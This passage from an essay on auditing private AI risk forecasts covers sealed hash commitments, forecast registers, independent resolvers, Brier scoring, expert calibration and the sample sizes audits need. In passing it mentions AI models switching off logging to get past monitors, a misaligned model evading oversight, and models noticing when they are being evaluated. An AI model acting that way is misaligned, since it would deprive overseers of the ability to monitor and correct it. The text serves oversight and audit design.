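Murray and colleagues give the example of being 90% confident that expected annual damage will exceed $1 billion if a model reaches a certain score, but nobody can observe expected damage. If there is a 2% chance each year of a $60 billion disaster and otherwise no damage, the expected damage is $1.2 billion, but 98% of years will show none. A client should instead ask for the probability that actual damage in a year will exceed a given amount, a form the same paper also offers.

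A client can also score each step of the model, which matters because errors in two steps can cancel out. If the experts estimate twice the true number of attempts and half the true success rate, their forecast of total damage will be accurate until one of the two changes. Security firms and hospitals could count deceptive emails, break-ins and ransom payments within months. Murray and colleagues describe work by Rodriguez and colleagues that drew on more than 12,000 real incidents of AI use in cyberattacks, so some steps already have data to start from.

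Few people know both AI and, say, hospital ransomware well. Murray and colleagues therefore explore using language models as the experts, once someone has compared the models' estimates with those of humans. This would be cheap, and analysts could repeat the exercise each time a new AI system came out. But agreement with human experts on an unresolved question shows only that a model reproduces their views, including their mistakes. Ten simulated experts built on the same model may also make the same error, and their agreement would then make the final range too narrow. A track record on the steps that can be counted would be a better qualification, because models and humans can be scored on the same questions against the same outcomes. Buyers should also be wary of a developer that uses its own model to estimate the risk from its own model.

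### Too few outcomes to check against

Real outcomes are the scarcest of the things needed for scoring. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm that can be traced directly to AI, which makes it hard to validate any risk model. They mention biological weapons as a partial exception, because the lack of recent attacks sets an upper limit on the risk. That limit is loose, since 25 years without a major attack only rule out a steady yearly risk above about 11%, at the usual 5% significance level. The experts in the biosecurity study estimated 0.3%, and the record is also consistent with a risk 30 times higher. In addition, the record covers years in which attackers mostly had no capable AI to help them.

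Even a good count of attacks doesn't show how many were due to AI. If ransomware damage doubles, the cause may be better tools or more criminals. If it stays level, AI may have helped defenders as much as attackers. Forecasts of total damage can be scored, but estimating AI's share requires comparisons, such as experiments in which some testers get AI and others don't.

Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) brought together 22 experts for *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which lists validation among the field's unsolved questions. The paper traces risk-modeling methods to the 1975 reactor study and explains why they transfer poorly to AI. Nuclear engineers can list most of the ways a reactor can fail, but a general-purpose AI works in open-ended settings and can fail in ways that hide the failure. Unlisted failures add nothing to a risk model's total, so the less complete the list, the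 more the model will tend to underestimate the risk.

Jackson and colleagues also point out that the EU's Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling without defining it, and that experts disagree about what it is. A regulator can therefore require a developer to have a risk model but has little basis for rejecting a poor one. Past accuracy on the steps that can be counted would be a reasonable first criterion.

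### What government agencies have produced

Government assessments of AI risk have often lacked the basic elements of a forecast. In 2023 President Biden ordered the federal agencies responsible for critical infrastructure, such as energy, water and finance, to assess the risks of using AI there. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the assessments in December 2024. All of them described how the sectors might use AI, but none fully evaluated the level of risk, because none had a measure that combined how bad a harm would be with how likely it was. The auditors blamed gaps in the Department of Homeland Security's guidance and recommended that the department improve it. This was a process standard, and it was the right one to apply first, because assessments that don't give likelihoods can't later be scored for accuracy.

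In January 2024, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre judged that AI would "almost certainly" increase the volume and impact of cyberattacks over the next two years. The British government publishes a scale that ties such words to numbers, and "almost certain" means at least 95%. The judgement therefore has a probability and a deadline, which makes it easier to score than most company reports. It is still hard to score, because the Centre didn't say how to measure the volume of attacks or separate AI's contribution from other causes. Almost anyone would also have expected criminals to use a helpful new tool, so a correct prediction is weak evidence of the Centre's skill. A forecast of the share of ransomware cases in which investigators would find signs of AI use would have been more informative.

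California receives private assessments most regularly. SB 53, a state law that took effect in January 2026, requires large AI developers to send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. The summaries are due every three months unless a developer sets another reasonable schedule and tells the office in writing, and they are exempt from public records requests. Jackson and colleagues count SB 53 among the rules that leave the method of assessment largely undefined, so a summary need not contain any numbers.

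The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances. Like the Australian law behind the AECOM lawsuits, it tests whether a forecaster had good grounds, so a forecast can pass the test and still be wrong.

SB 53 defines the event fairly precisely, which most risk assessments do not. A catastrophic risk is a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. Developers could estimate the probability of such an incident in the coming year. They must also report critical safety incidents to the office that receives their risk assessments, so it already receives reports of some of the events needed to check them.

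## How a private AI forecast could be audited without publishing it

California's emergency office could compare a developer's risk estimates with its incident reports without publishing either. Outsiders would have to trust that nobody had changed the estimates afterwards, left out inaccurate ones or judged the outcomes too generously. Several existing tools can remove much of the need for that trust while keeping the forecasts private.

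### Sealed forecasts and the register

A sealed forecast is one that its author time-stamps in a form that nobody can change later. The usual tool is a cryptographic hash function, which turns any text into a fixed-length code called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces a hash of 64 letters and digits. The same text always gives the same hash, but changing one comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work back from the hash to the text, or to find a second text with the same hash.

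Suppose a supplier writes, "There is a 35% chance that a safety test will delay a major AI release by three months before the end of 2027." She hashes the sentence and sends only the hash to a regulator, who records the date. In January 2028 she gives the regulator the sentence, and the regulator hashes it again. If the two hashes match, she hasn't changed the sentence.

This simple seal doesn't keep the forecast secret if an outsider can guess the wording, which is easy if the client uses standard questions. The outsider can hash the sentence with each whole percentage from 0% to 100% and see which of the 101 results matches. A laptop can do that in well under a second. To prevent this, the supplier adds a long random string to the sentence before hashing it, and reveals the string when she opens the forecast. A string of 128 random bits has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a computer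 that tried a trillion a second would need about ten billion billion years to go through them.

The date on a seal is only as reliable as the person who recorded it. A hash in the supplier's own files doesn't prove when the forecast was made, because she could have created it yesterday. She could also claim to have lost the random string needed to open a forecast that turned out badly. To guard against this, the client can keep a copy of the string, or the contract can give any forecast that nobody can open a Brier score of 1, the worst possible.

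Sealing forecasts doesn't prove that the list of forecasts is complete. The tipster who wrote to 32 clients could have sealed every letter, and the client who received five correct predictions would have found five valid seals. An organization that commissions forecasts therefore needs a numbered register of everything it commissioned, including drafts, updates and cancelled projects. Each entry records the hash, the supplier's name, the deadline, the resolution criteria and who will decide the outcome.

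The client can commit itself to the whole register by publishing a single hash. It hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until one hash remains. To prove later that one of 64 forecasts was in the register, it reveals that forecast, its random string and six other hashes, without disclosing the other 63 forecasts.

A register still misses forecasts that nobody enters, such as a quick estimate that a consultant gives an executive by phone. Accountants could catch some omissions by comparing the register with consultants' invoices. The client could also forbid its staff to show regulators or investors any forecast that isn't on the register. Since 2005, leading medical journals have similarly refused to publish clinical trials that researchers didn't register at the start.

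Someone who does not use the forecasts should keep the register. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), the Code requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance. The assurance staff seem the best choice, because the managers who own a risk may want to leave out forecasts that reflect badly on them.

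### Who decides what happened

A dispute over Anthropic's research shows why the company that made or bought a forecast shouldn't decide whether it came true. Anthropic's threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" is met when progress is twice as fast as before AI contributed much and AI is plausibly the reason. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version, Anthropic conceded that the overall factor could plausibly be above 2.

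METR read the private version, and calculated from one of the company's leading indicators that the factor was 1.97. It concluded in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the models was low but that they had plausibly crossed the threshold already. In early November, Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already done so. (She works at METR but had no part in that project.)

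A forecaster who gave an 80% chance of crossing the threshold by the end of October would get a squared error of 0.64 if Anthropic decided the outcome and 0.04 if Cotra did. The measurements are consistent with either judgment. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's estimates of the acceleration range from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the researchers analyse the benchmarks, and fall to 1.4 if they include other companies' models.

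The contract should specify the tests and the method of analysis, and appoint a resolver who neither wrote nor bought the forecast. Two resolvers working separately would be better, with a third to settle disagreements. The resolvers don't need to see the probabilities, and hiding them stops the resolvers from favouring the supplier and means they could leak only the questions. But if only the developer's internal records can show what happened, the resolvers also need access to those records and have to trust that they are genuine.

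### Pooled scores and delayed disclosure

The client can publish a supplier's average score, the baseline's average score and the number of forecasts nobody could resolve, while keeping the individual forecasts secret. It has to release such figures in batches. If the average Brier score is 0.150 after 20 forecasts and 0.166 after 21, the latest forecast must have scored

21 × 0.166 − 20 × 0.150 = 0.486, and √0.486 ≈ 0.70.

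Anyone who knows that the event didn't happen can now work out that the supplier had given it about a 70% chance. Publishing scores once a year, with each covering at least 20 new forecasts, would prevent this. A pooled score can also hide a serious weakness, because a supplier may do well on fifty routine questions and badly on five important ones. If there are enough forecasts, the client can publish separate averages for the important ones.

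Delayed disclosure lets outsiders check the resolvers too. The client publishes the sealed forecasts on a date fixed in the contract, perhaps two years after the last deadline. By then, much of the sensitive information in an AI forecast, such as the test score a developer expects from its next model, is harmless. But a forecast that describes how to evade the screening of DNA orders stays dangerous until someone closes the gap. The contract therefore needs exceptions, and whoever controls them can use them to hide mistakes.

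The exceptions can easily become broad. In METR's study of Anthropic's research pace, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk, along with a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

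Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes newer terms that are stricter on the company. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports. It can demand redactions only in narrow categories fixed in advance, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified. A forecasting contract could copy these terms and also require a list of everything withheld. A redacted forecast's score could still count towards the published average.

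### Testing the experts today

Nobody can score a forecast about 2030 yet, but a client can test the people who make it. The best-known method is mathematician Roger Cooke's classical model, a form of expert elicitation (getting probabilities from experts in a structured way and combining them). The experts answer the real questions along with seed questions, whose answers the assessor knows or will soon know but the experts don't.

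For each quantity, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high value. The truth should fall below the low value 5% of the time, between the low and middle values 45% of the time, between the middle and high values 45% of the time, and above the high value 5% of the time. If p stands for these expected shares and s for the shares of N seed answers that actually landed in each part, the assessor calculates

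2N × the sum over the four parts of s × ln(s/p)

and looks up, in a standard statistical table, roughly how often a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. That probability is the calibration score. Here are two experts with ten seed questions each:

| Expert | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
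| A | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.83 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 0.002 |

Each expert also gets an information score, which is higher for narrower ranges. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The final forecast is the weighted average of the experts' answers. Expert B, whose ranges missed the truth six times out of ten, would have less than a hundredth of A's weight even with twice A's information score.

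Early tests of the model scored the weighted forecasts on the same seed questions that had set the weights, which favours the method. Robert Clemen, a decision analyst, criticised this in 2008. Colson and Cooke (2017) responded with a review of 33 commissioned studies, in which they set the weights using 80% of the seed questions and tested the result on the rest. On a combined measure of calibration and information, weighting by score beat equal weighting in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result this strong would occur about once in a thousand times.

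The performance-weighted forecasts did better overall because they were about twice as informative, but they were somewhat less well calibrated than the equally weighted ones. A client who mainly fears a bad surprise might reasonably prefer equal weights.

The test also assumes that someone who does well on the seed questions will do well on the real ones, so the two should be as similar as possible. For AI risk, a developer's unpublished records would supply good seed questions because outside experts can't look up the answers:

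| Seed question | Real question it supports |
|---|---|
| What share of last month's staged attempts to switch off logging did monitors catch? | Could a misaligned model get past the company's oversight? |
| How many accounts did the company ban last quarter for attempted cyberattacks? | How much will criminal misuse grow next year? |
| How did an unreleased model score on a test of research skills? | When will AI double the pace of research? |
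| What share of novices completed a laboratory task in a trial with unpublished results? | How much does AI add to biological risk? |

The gap between the columns is still wide, especially in the first row. Existing evidence isn't encouraging either, since accuracy on short-run questions didn't predict forecasters' views of extinction risk in the 2022 tournament. The future may also differ from the period that supplied the seed questions. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) reports that, in some economic models, automated research could compress many years of progress into months. An expert who is well calibrated about this quarter's results might forecast poorly under those conditions. Seed questions are therefore better for identifying overconfident experts than for certifying that the others are reliable.

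### One audit from start to finish

Suppose a ministry buys a report on AI risk over the next 18 months, and the supplier and an auditor agree on 60 dated claims in it. Some of these claims may be adapted from caveats. For example, Anthropic lists as a limitation in its August report that models may be aware, more often than the company believes, that they are being evaluated. A dated claim based on this caveat could give the probability that, by June 2027, an outside evaluator will find that the next model voices suspicion of being evaluated in more than half of a fixed set of tests.

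The supplier seals its 60 probabilities, and the auditor seals a baseline forecast for each question. Once the deadlines have passed and the resolvers have decided the outcomes, the auditor calculates each forecast's squared error, which is the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). The auditor then subtracts the supplier's squared error from the baseline's on every question. If the supplier said 70%, the baseline said 50% and the event happened, the supplier gains 0.25 − 0.09 = 0.16. If it didn't happen, the supplier loses 0.49 − 0.25 = 0.24.

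Suppose the supplier's average advantage is 0.05 and the results for single questions typically differ from that average by 0.20. The standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves an average, is 0.20/√60, or about 0.026. The true advantage could then plausibly lie anywhere from just below zero to 0.10, so the audit narrowly fails to show that the supplier beat the baseline. To reach the usual 5% significance level, the auditor needs

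(1.96 × 0.20 / 0.05)² ≈ 61 independent questions.

A supplier whose true advantage is 0.05 would pass such a test only about half the time, because the measured advantage would fall below 0.05 by chance as often as above it. To give that supplier an 80% chance of passing, the auditor must replace 1.96 with 2.80 and use about 125 questions.

An advantage of 0.05 may be optimistic against a tough baseline. In *From Narrative to Auditable Forecasts*, Cao, Du and colleagues (2026) built an AI forecasting system that scored 0.1225 on questions from the betting site Polymarket, compared with 0.1494 for the market's own prices, an advantage of 0.027. With the same spread of 0.20, an advantage of that size would need about 212 independent questions to reach significance and about 434 to have an 80% chance of reaching it.

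Questions about AI are also far from independent. If the results of n questions all correlate with one another at r, they are worth only

n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

independent questions. With a correlation of just 0.05, the ministry's 60 questions are worth about 15, and no number of extra questions of the same kind could ever be worth more than 20.

The auditor can improve the test by spreading the questions over unrelated topics. If the report covers 12 topics with five questions each, and results correlate at 0.2 within a topic but not between topics, the 60 questions provide as much information as about 33 independent ones. The supplier would then have about a 30% chance of passing.

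Pooling several contracts helps for the same reason. Four such reports from different years would be equivalent to about 133 independent questions, enough for the 80% chance, if the errors in each report are unrelated to those in the others. The result would apply to the supplier's work in general and couldn't show whether a particular report was good.

A single report can still expose gross overconfidence. For example, a supplier might give ten unrelated events a 90% chance each, and only six happen. If those probabilities were right, the chance of six or fewer happening would be just over 1%.

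### Who would do it

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets out the fullest plan for outside audits of AI companies. Independent auditors would get secure access to non-public information so they could verify developers' claims about safety and security. The audits would cover misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI. Standard terms would stop companies from seeking out a lenient auditor, and a non-profit body would accredit auditors and could revoke their accreditation. The proposal's summary doesn't mention forecasts, but a dated forecast is a claim, so auditors could verify it without any change to the plan.

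Existing arrangements are narrower, and none appears to include scoring a company's forecasts. METR's team at Anthropic assesses risks, incidents and safety practices. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four embedded assessors (Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire), each of which works within an agreed scope. The assessors publish independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. OpenAI's earlier work with outside testers focused on particular model capabilities, such as hacking and planning laboratory experiments.

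Six companies have also promised the White House that they will hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, in The Jerusalem Post, quotes the White House as saying the auditors will "monitor model safety". *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the pledges are voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish. The companies aim to have independent board committees review their compliance by the end of January. Such a committee could easily ask for a scored forecast of next year's safety incidents, but it is not required to.

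The EU's AI Office is developing a system for scoring external evaluators. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models* describes criteria for the qualifications and independence of people who test models. The Office could add a scored forecasting record to these qualifications, at least for evaluators who predict what future models will do.

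These evaluators already make their own forecasts. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent research at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. That is a useful judgement with a deadline, and METR could record it in a register with a probability attached.

Critics doubt that embedded evaluators can hold a company to account. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff, is too close to the industry and has only the authority Anthropic chooses to give it. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It takes no payment for its assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, though companies give it access to their models.

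An auditor's social ties to the company matter less for scoring forecasts than for judging risk, because anyone who sees the opened forecasts can recalculate the scores. A bigger problem is that the company could dismiss the auditor just before a batch of bad forecasts came due, so a body that the company can't dismiss should hold the hashes.

A government office could resolve private AI forecasts, but governments have their own interests. Staff at CAISSI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). An office in that position would be a poor choice to resolve forecasts about the administration's own AI policy.

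### Objections to scoring private forecasts

A supplier that helps to choose the questions will prefer easy ones. Comparing its forecasts with a baseline removes most of the benefit of doing so, because the baseline gets the easy questions right too. The supplier could still pick questions on which the baseline is predictably bad. If the baseline is a trend line, for example, these could be questions about a trend that a new law has just disrupted. To prevent this, the supplier and the client could agree on 200 questions and let the auditor draw 60 at random.

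Hedging is a harder problem because a badly designed audit can reward it. Suppose a supplier correctly judges that each of 60 unrelated events has a 70% chance of happening, while the baseline forecast is 50%. If it reports 70%, its expected advantage over the baseline is 0.04 per question, and it has about a 39% chance of beating the baseline by a statistically significant margin. If it hedges and reports 60%, its expected advantage falls to 0.03, but its results vary only half as much, so its chance of a significant win rises to about 72%. A client should therefore base payment on the average score and never on whether the supplier passes a significance test.

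Lawyers will worry that a court could later see a written estimate such as "a 2% chance of catastrophe this year". Brundage and colleagues recommend legal safe harbours for good-faith safety research and auditing, on condition that auditors follow best practice. Lawmakers would have to extend that protection to a company's own forecasts. Until they do, a company has an understandable reason to write "low" instead of a number. A record of careful estimates might help a company in court by showing that it had reasonable grounds for what it did, but few lawyers would want to rely on that.

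Scoring could also make people less candid, which Shell's planners would have considered a disaster. A client can leave its scenario workshop unscored, ask participants for private probabilities afterwards, and enter only the group's average in the register. Participants can then say outrageous things in the workshop without affecting their record. This protects candour better than scoring individuals does, but it gives each person less reason to work hard on their probabilities.

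An audit would take modest effort compared with a full safety assessment. METR's study of Anthropic took a small team 11 weeks and included interviews with about 15 employees. Friedman and Zeckhauser assumed a pace of one judgement per working day for intelligence forecasts, at which each resolver would need 12 weeks for 60 claims. That could still be more work than a small report justifies. The client could score a random third of the claims, which would keep the incentive to be honest, but the client would have to wait for more reports before learning much about the supplier.

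Every extra reader increases the risk of a leak. Resolvers see only the questions, but even those can reveal what a client fears. Brundage and colleagues suggest letting a few auditors read the most sensitive material on the company's premises, under strict confidentiality agreements, or having AI analyse information that is too sensitive to share. A program running in the client's building could calculate the scores and release only the averages.

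Cotra (2026) objects more fundamentally to relying on private audits. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, she argues that companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to verify or disprove, and that outsiders can't tell a good evaluator from a lax one without seeing the evidence. She thinks the field needs much more published evidence before it needs verification. This is a serious objection to an auditor's private opinion that a risk is low. It has less force against a sealed forecast about a public event, because outsiders can eventually check both the probability and the outcome, but it still applies to a forecast that stays redacted permanently.

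### The case for judging only the process

Some clients may prefer to audit only how the forecasters worked. The auditor can report findings before the client acts, whereas the scores for a report about 2030 will arrive after the decisions it was meant to inform. The auditor can also spot a bad argument without needing 125 independent questions. For the rarest catastrophes, a process audit is the only kind that could be finished within a lifetime. It also doesn't penalize a forecaster whose warning led the client to prevent the disaster.

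Process auditors can find mistakes that no score would reveal. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February risk report, it objected to the company's use of a staff survey as evidence because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to similar surveys. A company can act on criticism like that, but it couldn't tell from a poor Brier score what to fix. And if the true factor behind Anthropic's August statement was 1.97, a scorer would have marked "not yet by a factor of 2" as correct, and only a reader with the private version could have seen that the company was less sure than it sounded.

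A process standard can also be demanding. Cao and colleagues' system has to start from a base probability, usually taken from a quantitative model, and then state how much each further consideration changes the odds. For example, a base probability of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. If one factor doubles the odds and another multiplies them by 0.8, the result is 0.4, or a probability of about 29%. An auditor can check the data behind the base probability and whether the two factors count the same evidence twice.

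But process audits can be superficial. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) describe their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* as relatively lightweight because they worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could also veto publication, though it removed nothing.

Even a thorough process auditor has to assume that the approved method works. Cao and colleagues instead tested their method by running their system with and without the adjustments to the base probability and scoring both versions on questions that had since resolved. They found that the adjustments made the forecasts more accurate.
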